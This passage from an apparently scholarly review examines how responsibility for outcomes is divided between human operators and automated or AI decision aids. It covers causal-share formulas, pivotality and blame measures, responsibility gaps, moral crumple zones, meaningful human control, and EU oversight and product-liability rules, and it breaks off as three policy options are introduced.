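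| AI's role in the story | Reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommends, and the reviewer can reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Readers rated the reviewer as less responsible when the AI did more, but the AI's rating rose by more than the reviewer's fell. Readers were evidently not dividing a fixed total between the two, as they would if they were assigning causal shares. Even the reviewer who did little more than confirm the result got a rating near the middle of the scale.

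Liu and Li acknowledge the limits of their study. The three stories differed in what the AI could do, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so the results cannot show which difference mattered. The responsibility score combined legal responsibility, blame and the duty to prevent errors. The participants were not lawyers and read about a single fictional case, and the study does not show how a court would decide. Liu and Li started with 318 candidate records and kept 300, but their files do not show why the other 18 dropped out or whether those people had already read a story. The differences between the groups are large enough that the missing records are unlikely to explain them.

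Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the cheese factory: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager, the chief financial officer and a production-line worker. In the first incident, an operator obeys a false alert and flushes a full tank with detergent, ruining 2,000 litres of milk worth 10,000 shekels. The supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The control-room operator thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four held him fully responsible, and some said he should have consulted the supervisor.

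In the second incident, the tank had been filling the production line for some hours, so the alert was more plausible, and the loss was only 2,000 shekels. The supervisor and both managers held the operator only partly responsible, although he had again obeyed a false alert. Their answers do not show whether the more plausible alert or the smaller loss made them more lenient.

In the third case, the operator doubts an alert that a tank is empty and walks over to check. The tank is empty, and the check delays production by 15 minutes, at a cost of 750 shekels. Most of the five approved of what he did, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the line worker still held him responsible for the delay. These three therefore assigned him some responsibility for a loss whether he obeyed the alert or checked it.

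Douer and colleagues treat the gap between these judgements and the calculated human share of zero as a sign of bias. They describe the answers as anecdotal because they come from only five people. The judgements and the calculated share also may not measure the same thing. The share of zero is a theoretical value for an operator who always obeys. The real operator said that someone who suspects a false alert should check, so his own measured share may be above zero. The managers were judging one incident, and they knew in hindsight that a colleague had the decisive information.

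Whether the operator should have called the supervisor depends on what such calls cost. An operator who receives an alert does not know whether it is false. About one alert in 3,900 is false, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels, so calling every time would save money only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels, even if a call always exposed the false alert. A screen that showed when each tank was last filled would give the operator the same information without a call.

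## Assessing the human's part in a single past event

An average over many cases, such as the cheese factory operator's share of zero, cannot show what anyone contributed to one accident. The factory inspector's share of 12 per cent with the better module, for example, describes neither the 16 or so items in 1,000 on which the inspector overrules the light nor the rest, on which the inspector follows it. The share cannot be calculated from a single event either. Entropy measures variation, and a single alert followed by a single response has none, so the formula for the human share gives zero divided by zero.

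After an accident, someone usually has to judge one decision. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of over $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether the resignations were justified. The answer depends on how somebody should have interpreted this warning, given what they knew at the time, not on how much influence bank staff usually have over the handling of alerts.

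### Whose act was decisive

One approach is to ask how close a person's act came to deciding the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. An act that was not a cause of the outcome scores 0. Psychologists call an act *pivotal* if changing it alone would have changed the result, so this is often known as the pivotality measure.

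Suppose a candidate wins a committee vote 11–0. Five supporters would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before any one remaining supporter's vote became decisive. N is therefore 5, and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so N would be 0 and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees do not divide up a fixed total, so several people can each be fully responsible.

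The same count works for an operator and a machine. The scores below assume that each of them decides without regard to the other.

| System | What happened | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon fires only if the module says "target" and the operator approves | Both say yes and it fires | 1 | 1 |
| The same weapon | Both say no and it holds fire | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A car slows if either the driver or the automatic system brakes | Both brake and it slows | 1/2 | 1/2 |
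| The same car | Neither brakes and it crashes | 1 | 1 |

An operator who approves every object labelled a target therefore scores 1 for each shot, although the same operator's average share is zero.

The scores also depend on how the analyst models the system. If the weapon operator copies the label, changing the label from "non-target" to "target" would have been enough to make the weapon fire. The module's score for holding fire then rises from 1/2 to 1, while the operator's stays at 1/2. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two closely related models can give different verdicts and that neither has to be the "right" one. He regards this as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model better represents the world, as lawyers already do. Changes are harder to count when they involve speeds or distances rather than votes. *Causal Analysis of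 Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) therefore builds a measure of distance into the definition and illustrates it with a crash among several obstacles.

Douer and Meyer decided against using the pivotality measure when they developed their own average share. They objected that it is deterministic and applies to one known set of actions and one known outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over future events. This is not a problem after an accident, when the actions and the outcome are known. They also objected that people and machines are rarely complete substitutes, like the two sets of brakes, or complete complements, like the label and the approval. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a causal model can include the machine's influence on the person, as the example of the copying operator shows. A more serious drawback for an investigator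 is that an operator who approved a shot after careful thought and one who approved it without looking both score 1.

### How much seemed to depend on the person beforehand

When people judge responsibility, they also consider how important someone's role seemed before the event. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, call this *criticality*. In the simple version that best matched people's judgements, a team member whose success is necessary has a criticality of 1, and members who can stand in for one another split that value equally.

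In one experiment, 40 people rated how responsible one player was for a team's result in a clicking game. Some teams needed every player to succeed, and others needed only one. In two situations where a single change would have made the player's performance decisive, the average rating was 25 when the player was less critical and 66 when the player was more critical. Ratings also rose with pivotality, which is higher when fewer changes are needed to make the player's performance decisive. With criticality held constant, the average rating was 48 when two changes were needed and over 80 when none was. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with pivotality alone, 0.67 with criticality alone and 0.90 with a weighted combination of the two.

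If these judgements carry over from games to machines, an operator whose approval is compulsory would seem highly responsible even when the approval is a formality. A driver who fails to brake would seem less responsible if the car also has automatic brakes, even though the driver could have prevented the crash in either car. But the experiment shows how people assign responsibility, which may not be how they should. In addition, the players in a team had the same information about the game, while an operator and an alarm usually have different evidence.

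### The belief and the act

Douer and Meyer's own measures for single events start from that evidence. If the machine chose and carried out the action alone, as when a car brakes on its own, they put the human's contribution at zero. If the person chose the action, they ask how much the person contributed to the belief behind it, and how reasonable the action was given that belief.

To measure the contribution to the belief, an analyst works out three probabilities that, say, an item is defective. One uses only the person's own evidence, another uses only the machine's output, and the last combines both by Bayes' rule. The human's part is

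$$\frac{D(\text{combined},\ \text{machine})}{D(\text{combined},\ \text{machine}) + D(\text{combined},\ \text{human})}$$

where D is the distance between two sets of probabilities. If the person's evidence makes no difference to the combined belief, the human's part is 0. If the machine's output makes no difference, it is 1.

D is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which runs from 0 to 1. It can be written in terms of entropy, with M as the average of the two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

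$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)}$$

The square root is easy to miss because it appears only in the paper's appendix and the quantity under it has a very similar name, the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*.

Reasonableness depends on the expected payoff, U, of each action under the combined belief:

$$\text{reasonableness} = \frac{e^{U(\text{chosen action})}}{e^{U(\text{best action})}}$$

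The *softmax* function turns the expected payoff of each action into a probability that a person would choose it, allowing for the fact that people sometimes pick the worse of two almost equal options. Reasonableness is the probability of the action the person chose divided by the probability of the action with the highest expected payoff. An action with the highest expected payoff always scores 1, even if it turns out badly.

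### A false alarm

In this example, the inspector with a d' of 1 works with the module with a d' of 2.3. As before, 40 per cent of items are defective, a correct decision gains 1 point, discarding a good item loses 1 and accepting a defective one loses 2. The module shows a red light for a good item. The inspector's own reading of the item's length is one standard deviation below the midpoint between good and defective items, which suggests it is good.

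Before any evidence, the odds of a defect are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. The reading is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, times as likely for a defective item as for a good one, so on its own it lowers the odds to 0.25, a probability of 0.20. The red light is seven times as likely for a defective item, so on its own it raises the odds to 4.7, a probability of 0.82. Together they bring the odds to 0.67 × 0.37 × 7, or about 1.7, a probability of 0.63.

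The combined belief is a distance of 0.184 from the belief based on the light and 0.382 from the belief based on the reading, so the human's part is 0.184 ÷ (0.184 + 0.382), or 32.5 per cent. Without the square roots it would be 19 per cent. Douer and Meyer's worked example confirms that they take the square roots, because it gives a human part of 79 per cent and would give about 93 per cent without them.

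Discarding the item has an expected payoff of 0.63 − 0.37, or 0.26 points. Accepting it has an expected payoff of 0.37 − 2 × 0.63, or −0.90. Because discarding has the higher expected payoff, it scores 1 and is completely reasonable, even though the item is good and discarding it is a mistake. Accepting scores e^(−1.16), or 0.31.

The reading lowered the probability of a defect from 0.82 to 0.63, so it moved the inspector towards the right answer. A reading one standard deviation above the midpoint would have supported the mistake, but the human's part would have been almost the same, at 31 per cent. A distance shows how far the person's evidence moved the belief but not in which direction, so it would be wrong to say that the inspector bears 32.5 per cent of the causal responsibility for the mistake. An investigator has to report the three probabilities as well as the distance.

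### How the belief and the act come apart

The table keeps the red light and changes only the inspector's reading, in standard deviations from the midpoint.

| Reading | Chance of a defect, from the reading | Chance of a defect, combined | Human's part | Reasonableness of discarding | Reasonableness of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 82% | 0% | 1 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 20% | 63% | 32.5% | 1 | 0.31 |
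| −1.95 | 9% | 40% | 54% | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 3% | 19% | 72% | 0.35 | 1 |

With a reading of 0, the inspector's evidence doesn't help, so the inspector contributes nothing to the belief. Accepting the item anyway is unreasonable, because the inspector has no evidence for overruling the light. With a reading of −3, the inspector contributes most of the belief, and overruling the light to accept the item is entirely reasonable. If that item turns out to be defective, a manager might see only that the inspector ignored a correct warning. Douer and Meyer give a similar example, in which a person reasonably overrules an alarm on strong evidence and the alarm turns out to have been right.

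Douer and Meyer calculate the human's part for an ideal person who combines the evidence correctly. The result is therefore the same whatever the real inspector does, and it cannot show whether the inspector paid any attention to the reading. They warn that a low figure can mislead if the person's own evidence would have led to nearly the same belief, and they advise reporting both distances along with the ratio.

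Reasonableness depends on the units of the payoffs. If the factory multiplied all its payoffs by 10, accepting the item in the worked example would score about 0.00001 instead of 0.31, although nothing else about the decision would have changed. Douer and Meyer, whose example uses payoffs of 10 and 20, observe that nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1. The formula reliably identifies the best action, but the size of a score below 1 means little unless the analyst has a reason for the scale, such as a record of how often people choose the worse option for a given difference in payoff.

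Neither measure accounts for a person's failure to look, because both use only what the person knew at the moment of decision. An inspector who never checks an item's length has no evidence except the light, so the human's part is 0 and discarding every red-light item scores 1. The same would be true of the weapon operator who had a camera and orders to use it but never did. An investigator would have to treat the decision not to look as a separate act, and ask what looking would have required and what it was likely to reveal.

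Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* offers a way to do part of this assessment. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear for an act's outcome, given either what they knew or what they ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which one rifle has live bullets. The man holding that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a doctor gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, his degree of blame is 0 given what he knew, but much higher if he should have known of the danger and checked.

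An inspector who discards a good item after seeing only the red light has a degree of blame of 0.18, the chance that a red-light item is good. If checking the length would have given a reading of −3, the degree of blame is 0.81 when judged by what the inspector ought to have known. These figures depend on the chance of a bad outcome and leave out payoffs and what else the inspector could have done. Chockler and Halpern say that a moral judgement would also have to consider intentions and alternatives.

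### What an investigator would have to know

To use Douer and Meyer's measures, an investigator needs to know how common defects were, how often the machine gave true and false alarms, what the person observed, how strongly that observation favoured one answer, and what each outcome was worth. The calculation also assumes that the person knew how reliable the machine was, and that the person and the machine did not tend to make the same errors.

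The person's observation is usually the hardest to recover. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows the height of every rectangle, but an alarm log does not record what an operator noticed or remembered. Hindsight may also change the account an operator gives after an accident. For the UBS case, Douer and Meyer suggest using the warning system's error rates and the employees' general ability to detect fraud. But their formula for a single event also requires the evidence the employees had about this particular trader, which error rates don't provide.

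When evidence is missing, an investigator may be able to say that a decision was reasonable but not how much the person contributed to it. Suppose an investigator of the false alarm can establish only that the inspector's reading was between 0 and −1.95. The human's part could then be anything from 0 to 54 per cent, but the decision to discard has a reasonableness score of 1 throughout that range.

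*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that systems of AI agents should keep records of causes and knowledge so that someone can calculate responsibility for a harm afterwards. In its scheme, the shares of all the parties who built or deployed the system, plus a remainder for institutions, add up to 1. The pivotality measure, by contrast, can give several parties a score of 1. For a person working with an alarm, useful records would include the display as the person saw it, the time each item appeared and any check the person made before acting.

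Responsibility can also depend on the order of events. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in a model that leaves out which rock hit, but including that detail lowers Billy's to 0 and can raise Suzy's to 1. Similarly, an investigator who knows only that the driver and the automatic system both braked would not know whose braking came first, and so could not settle how to divide responsibility between them.

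### Later causal models of human–AI decisions

Many decisions come in a sequence, where one choice affects both the situation and what people do next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes a new definition of causation for several agents who act in turn with incomplete information. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) considers an intensive-care patient for whom an AI suggests treatments that a clinician can override. An early suggestion can affect the patient directly and also change what the clinician does later. Its method isolates the effect that passes through the clinician by comparing three hypothetical courses of events. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) breaks down the effect of a single treatment decision in a similar case of sepsis.

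These methods can follow a mistake through a chain of decisions better than a formula for one item and one alarm light. But they need a model of how the patient and the clinician would have responded to treatments that nobody gave, which is harder to check than an alarm's error rate. Even a good model does not settle how to divide the blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several methods and concludes that none is best, because desirable properties conflict. It warns that applying a general method without justifying it for the case could harm the people blamed.

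Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, who measured the harm from systems in which an AI refers uncertain cases to a person, also classify individual errors. An error is *inevitable* if the person would have made it alone, and *avoidable* otherwise. They hold the person responsible for inevitable errors in cases the AI referred, and the AI and whoever designed the referral rule responsible for all other errors.

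They tested the scheme on a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays:

| Kind of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI referred the case | 2 | The human |
| Inevitable, but the AI did not refer it | 83 | The AI and the designer of the referral rule |
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the referral rule |

The human is therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. For the 83 in the middle row, the human would have made the same mistake if the AI had referred the case. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI and the designer responsible for these errors, because they think an AI should always consider asking for help. This judgement about how the system ought to behave does not follow from the causal model alone.

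The scheme also deals poorly with cases where the AI misleads a person, which are the cases that matter most for operators who approve a machine's proposals. Suppose the AI refers an X-ray to a radiologist with a wrong suggestion, and she accepts it, although she would have been right on her own. Under the scheme's definition, the error is avoidable, so the AI and the designer are responsible and the radiologist is not, even if she approved the suggestion without looking at the image.

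In the test, a stronger neural network stood in for the human, so the researchers could easily find out what the "human" would have decided alone by running the network on every image. A hospital cannot make a radiologist forget the AI's suggestion and read the same scan again. The nearest substitute might be to show the scan to several other radiologists who have not seen the suggestion. Their answers would indicate what a competent reader could have found in the image, but not what the original radiologist would have seen without the suggestion.

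## Blame and liability when the operator's causal share is small

Suppose an investigation finds that an operator followed a faulty module and someone was hurt, and that operators in that job hardly ever change what the system does. The operator's causal share is then small, but that does not settle whether anyone may blame the operator, whether a court may order the operator to pay, or who else should answer for the harm.

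### The argument for reducing blame

Moral responsibility requires some control over what happened (the *control condition*) and an ability to know what might follow (the *epistemic condition*). In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) include awareness of the consequences and a scope of influence in what they call the traditional concept of responsibility. They want to replace this concept with a more social one. On the traditional view, people have these capacities to different degrees, so responsibility also comes in degrees. An operator with little influence and little information would then deserve little blame.

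Douer and Meyer likewise treat the ability to control a system as necessary for responsibility. They worry that operators who contributed very little to a harm may be unjustly held liable and may also blame themselves. They hope their measure will expose such cases and perhaps change how the law treats them.

This argument is weak where it infers little control from a small share. The share measures what the operator contributed, not what the operator could have done. Both weapon operators have a share of zero, but only the one with a camera had grounds for refusing a particular shot. An investigator therefore has to find out why the share is small.

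| Why the share is small | The operator's excuse | Who else may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sees only the module's output | Strong | Whoever designed or accepted the display |
| The module is far more accurate than the operator | Strong, if following it was the best policy | Whoever tested and chose the module |
| Cases arrive too fast to check | Strong, unless the operator could have slowed the process | Whoever set the pace |
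| Managers punish mistaken overrides | Partial, because overruling was possible at a personal cost | The managers |
| The operator has good evidence and ignores it | Weak | The employer, if poor training or overwork explains the neglect |

### Omissions, duties and the choice to rely on a machine

People blame a lifeguard who looks at his phone while a swimmer drowns. He did not put the swimmer in danger, but saving swimmers was his job and he could have done it. Similarly, the usual complaint about someone who oversees a machine is that they failed to stop it. In Douer and Meyer's formula, an overseer who never intervenes has a causal share of zero, so a rule that made blame proportional to that share would reward neglect.

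The lifeguard's duty comes from his role. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe such duties as obligations to guard against particular harms, as a driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against harm in the operating theatre. Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, they hold that what people must answer for after an event depends on what they were obliged to guard against beforehand. But the control condition limits blame, so a company cannot make an operator blameworthy for missing an invisible fault by writing "detect all faults" into the job description.

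People may also answer for an earlier decision to rely on a machine. Philosophers call this *tracing*, and their standard example is a drunk driver who can no longer control the car but is responsible because of the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin for the result, because they knew the method was random.

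Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, but may override it in some circumstances, such as when the pilot of the other aircraft is clearly overriding theirs. Before the flight, the pilot must check, or have others check, that the cockpit allows the pilot to do what the job requires. A pilot who neglects this and later finds that the system prevents the right manoeuvre may be responsible for the collision. However, no pilot can inspect everything, and each relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

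Someone can be answerable for deciding to rely on a machine without being to blame. The factory inspector who relies on the better module will sometimes follow a wrong light, but would make even more mistakes by overruling the module more often. If the inspector had good reason to believe the module was that accurate, the decision to rely on it was justified.

Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. If two nurses each skip a check that would have caught a fatal dose, one nurse's failure does not halve the other's blame. Baum and colleagues express this by denying that responsibility is "a pie". A causal share of 12 per cent therefore does not cap the operator's blame at 12 per cent or reduce anyone else's blame by that amount.

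### The responsibility gap and its critics

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, but that machines that learn from their surroundings become very difficult for people to predict or control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do (summarised in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*).

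Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine itself could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Critics doubt that learning machines created the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm for which no individual was clearly to blame, which political theorists call the *problem of many hands*. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the AI version reduces either to many hands or to the question of whether a group can itself be responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not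 from advanced technology. The cheese factory's tank sensors do not learn, but when one fails and the operator flushes a full tank, the operator, the supervisor and the sensor's manufacturer might all be able to show that they acted reasonably.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the single term covers at least four gaps:

| Gap | What may be missing | How AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
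| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for wrongdoing | Nobody involved could individually have predicted or prevented an avoidable crash |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A government relies on a private company's system, which the public cannot easily examine |
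| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Engineers or managers consider only the technical benefits |

An operator's small causal share bears mainly on the culpability gap. A doctor, however, might have a large share in her diagnoses and still be unable to explain the part that came from the AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to worry about the culpability gap. If everyone has a good excuse, people have less incentive to be careful and victims are less likely to be compensated. People who want somebody to blame may also find a scapegoat.

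Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite view in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), arguing that AI leads to an *abundance* of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. His later work with Baum and colleagues shows how this could happen even when nobody made the harmful decision directly. In their example, a research group leader lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal seems reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students who want supervision.

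The leader did not decide any of these cases, so her share in them is zero by Douer and Meyer's formula. Baum and colleagues still hold her *answerable*, because she set the agent's priorities and her role includes supervising students. The students may demand her reasons whether or not she was at fault, so Baum and colleagues call this *strict moral answerability*. She is open to blame unless she can justify the refusals by showing that they were right, or excuse herself by showing that her instructions had a flaw she could not reasonably have known about.

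The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If the leader could not have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that general kind of harm.

Even if the reply succeeds, it does not refute Matthias, because many people can owe an answer for a harm without anyone being to blame. If the leader and the company that supplied the agent both have good excuses, they still owe an answer, but there is a gap in culpability. Baum and colleagues accept that their account guarantees only that someone must answer for the harm, and that who should compensate the victims is a separate question.

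Some philosophers would let people close the responsibility gap voluntarily. Nyholm, Lang and a co-author, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, propose that those involved take on some responsibility for things they are not strictly blameworthy for. Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects the idea that a person can agree in advance to be blamed, but thinks people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they will answer. Such a declaration would be worth little if an employer forced it on the operator with the least power to refuse.

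### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes the danger of blaming the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Her case studies include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but its indicator light on the control panel went off because the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident.

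Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in a confusing situation. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Elish argues that the attention to the pilots' errors hid how automation had helped create the conditions for those errors.

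These cases show how a crumple zone can form, but not how common it is, because Elish selected them to illustrate the idea. In both, the operators also made mistakes that affected the outcome. The commission on Three Mile Island did not blame the accident on the operators alone, and also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) holds that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless an organisation sets out who is accountable for what. The review draws on existing literature and does not test this.

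Experiments give some support to the idea of a moral crumple zone. Observers adjust too little for the machine's part, and readers still assign some responsibility to a reviewer who merely confirms an AI's decision. But these judgments may be reasonable if people are thinking of the person's duties. To establish that someone has become a moral crumple zone, an investigator must show that the person receives more blame than is justified by what they could have known and done. A small causal share is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the blame is excessive.

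### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is the requirement that humans have real control over a system. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) credit the campaign group Article 36 with introducing the term in a 2013 report on weapons, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions.

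The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so across a range of circumstances, including ones that did not arise. For example, it should detect any children at a target, without reporting any who are not there, and then change its behaviour as the responsible people's reasons require.

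A system can get the right results without tracking the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that accurately told wolves from huskies by detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, and an operator who saw only its correct answers would have had no way to know this.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold that person responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, the condition is not met. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but no one person has both parts of it.

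Meeting both conditions does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who uses a weapon because it cannot comply with the laws of war can meet both and is plainly culpable. People can also disagree about whose reasons count under the tracking condition and how reliably the system must respond to them.

#### A system with no operator

Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires a human to have some causal responsibility for the outcomes. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, control depends on how a person's reasons and understanding are connected to the system, even if that person is far from the final action. They also think a substantive causal contribution may not be enough for control, for instance if the person cannot appreciate what the system can do.

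The two accounts disagree about a version of the factory case. Suppose the factory makes brake parts and removes the inspector, leaving the module, with its d' of 2.3, to accept or discard every part alone. A safety engineer chose the module's criterion after testing it. She understands how often it will be wrong, accepts that she must answer for the results, and would change the setting if the parts were for a less dangerous use. With her cautious criterion of 0.03, the module passes fewer than two of the 400 defective parts in every 1,000. With a criterion of 1, it would pass about 50.

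Douer and Meyer's formula puts the human share at zero, because the module's output determines what happens to each part. On their premise, nobody has meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that the engineer does, if the module is reliable enough to satisfy the tracking condition. That verdict is more useful for deciding who should answer for a brake failure, because the engineer's one decision changes what happens to about 48 defective parts in every 1,000.

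Douer and Meyer could reply that their formula applies to the person who works alongside the module. An analyst could instead treat the engineer's setting as the human variable and count only the sensor readings as the machine's. Her share would then be about 37 per cent if the factory used the two settings equally often. If she never changed the setting, her share would return to zero, although she would have just as much power over the setting. The disagreement is therefore partly about whose contribution an analyst includes and partly about whether control requires any variation.

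Putting the inspector back could raise the human's causal share without restoring control. Suppose the engineer now assumes that the inspector will answer for the parts, and the inspector accepts this but badly underrates the module. The inspector will overrule it often and may have a large causal share, but neither person satisfies the tracing condition. Douer and Meyer need not call this meaningful control, because they treat causal responsibility as necessary for control but not sufficient. But they also propose using their measure to estimate how meaningful a person's involvement is, and a high value would be misleading here.

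### Where the remaining responsibility can go

Even if the operator has a good excuse, others may still have to answer for the outcome. A designer may have hidden the module's uncertainty, and the organisation that deployed it may have hired too few people to check its output. A military commander may answer for a decision to use a weapon under the separate rules of command responsibility. An insurer can pay a claim, but it cannot explain the decision or take the blame for it.

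Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some civil liability requires only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company may therefore have to pay for a harm even if it would be unfair to imprison any individual for it.

#### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a system, monitor its operation, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a safe stop. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

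The Act gives these duties to organisations. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not make the overseer personally liable or set a minimum causal share. Even in a system that fully complies, an overseer who rarely has reason to intervene may have a causal share close to zero. But an organisation that gives the overseer a stop button without the information needed to use it has not provided effective oversight.

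These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

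Article 14 may also be hard to satisfy for AI agents that take many small actions. Baum and colleagues think people can oversee such agents partly by setting limits in advance and reviewing the results. They argue that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if current technology does not allow effective oversight of it. They leave open whether using it anyway would break the law.

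#### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

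The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a third party's mistake to reduce what it owes the victim. Suppose a defective module prompts an operator to start a machine, the operator carelessly complies, and a visitor loses a hand. The manufacturer is liable to the visitor for the whole loss, however large the operator's causal share was. National law may allow it to recover part of the money from others. If the injured person's own fault contributed to the injury, a court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.

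A wrong output does not by itself prove a defect. The better factory module is wrong about one item in eight, and whether that makes it defective depends on the safety people are entitled to expect and on what the law requires. The directive also compensates only natural persons, so the cheese factory could not claim under it for ruined milk and would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other national law.

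#### Comparative fault

Claims against an operator or employer usually depend on negligence. Where several parties were negligent, *comparative fault* lets a court divide the loss among them. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law for American states, courts must consider both the nature of each party's conduct and how much it contributed to the damage. English courts weigh similar factors when they reduce compensation because the claimant was also careless.

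Douer and Meyer's share is an average, so it could at most help a court indirectly with the causal factor. It does not measure the quality of a person's conduct. A court could put no fault on an operator who had no camera but 30 per cent on one who ignored a clear camera image, even if that operator's average causal share was zero.

The division also does not settle who pays. Employers generally have to compensate people whom their employees negligently injure at work. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, who must then seek contributions from the rest. An operator who pays nothing may still lose a job or face prosecution, and so can still become a moral crumple zone even when an employer or insurer covers the loss.

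### Three policy options

Douer and Meyer expect that machines will exceed human abilities in more and more critical functions. They see three options.

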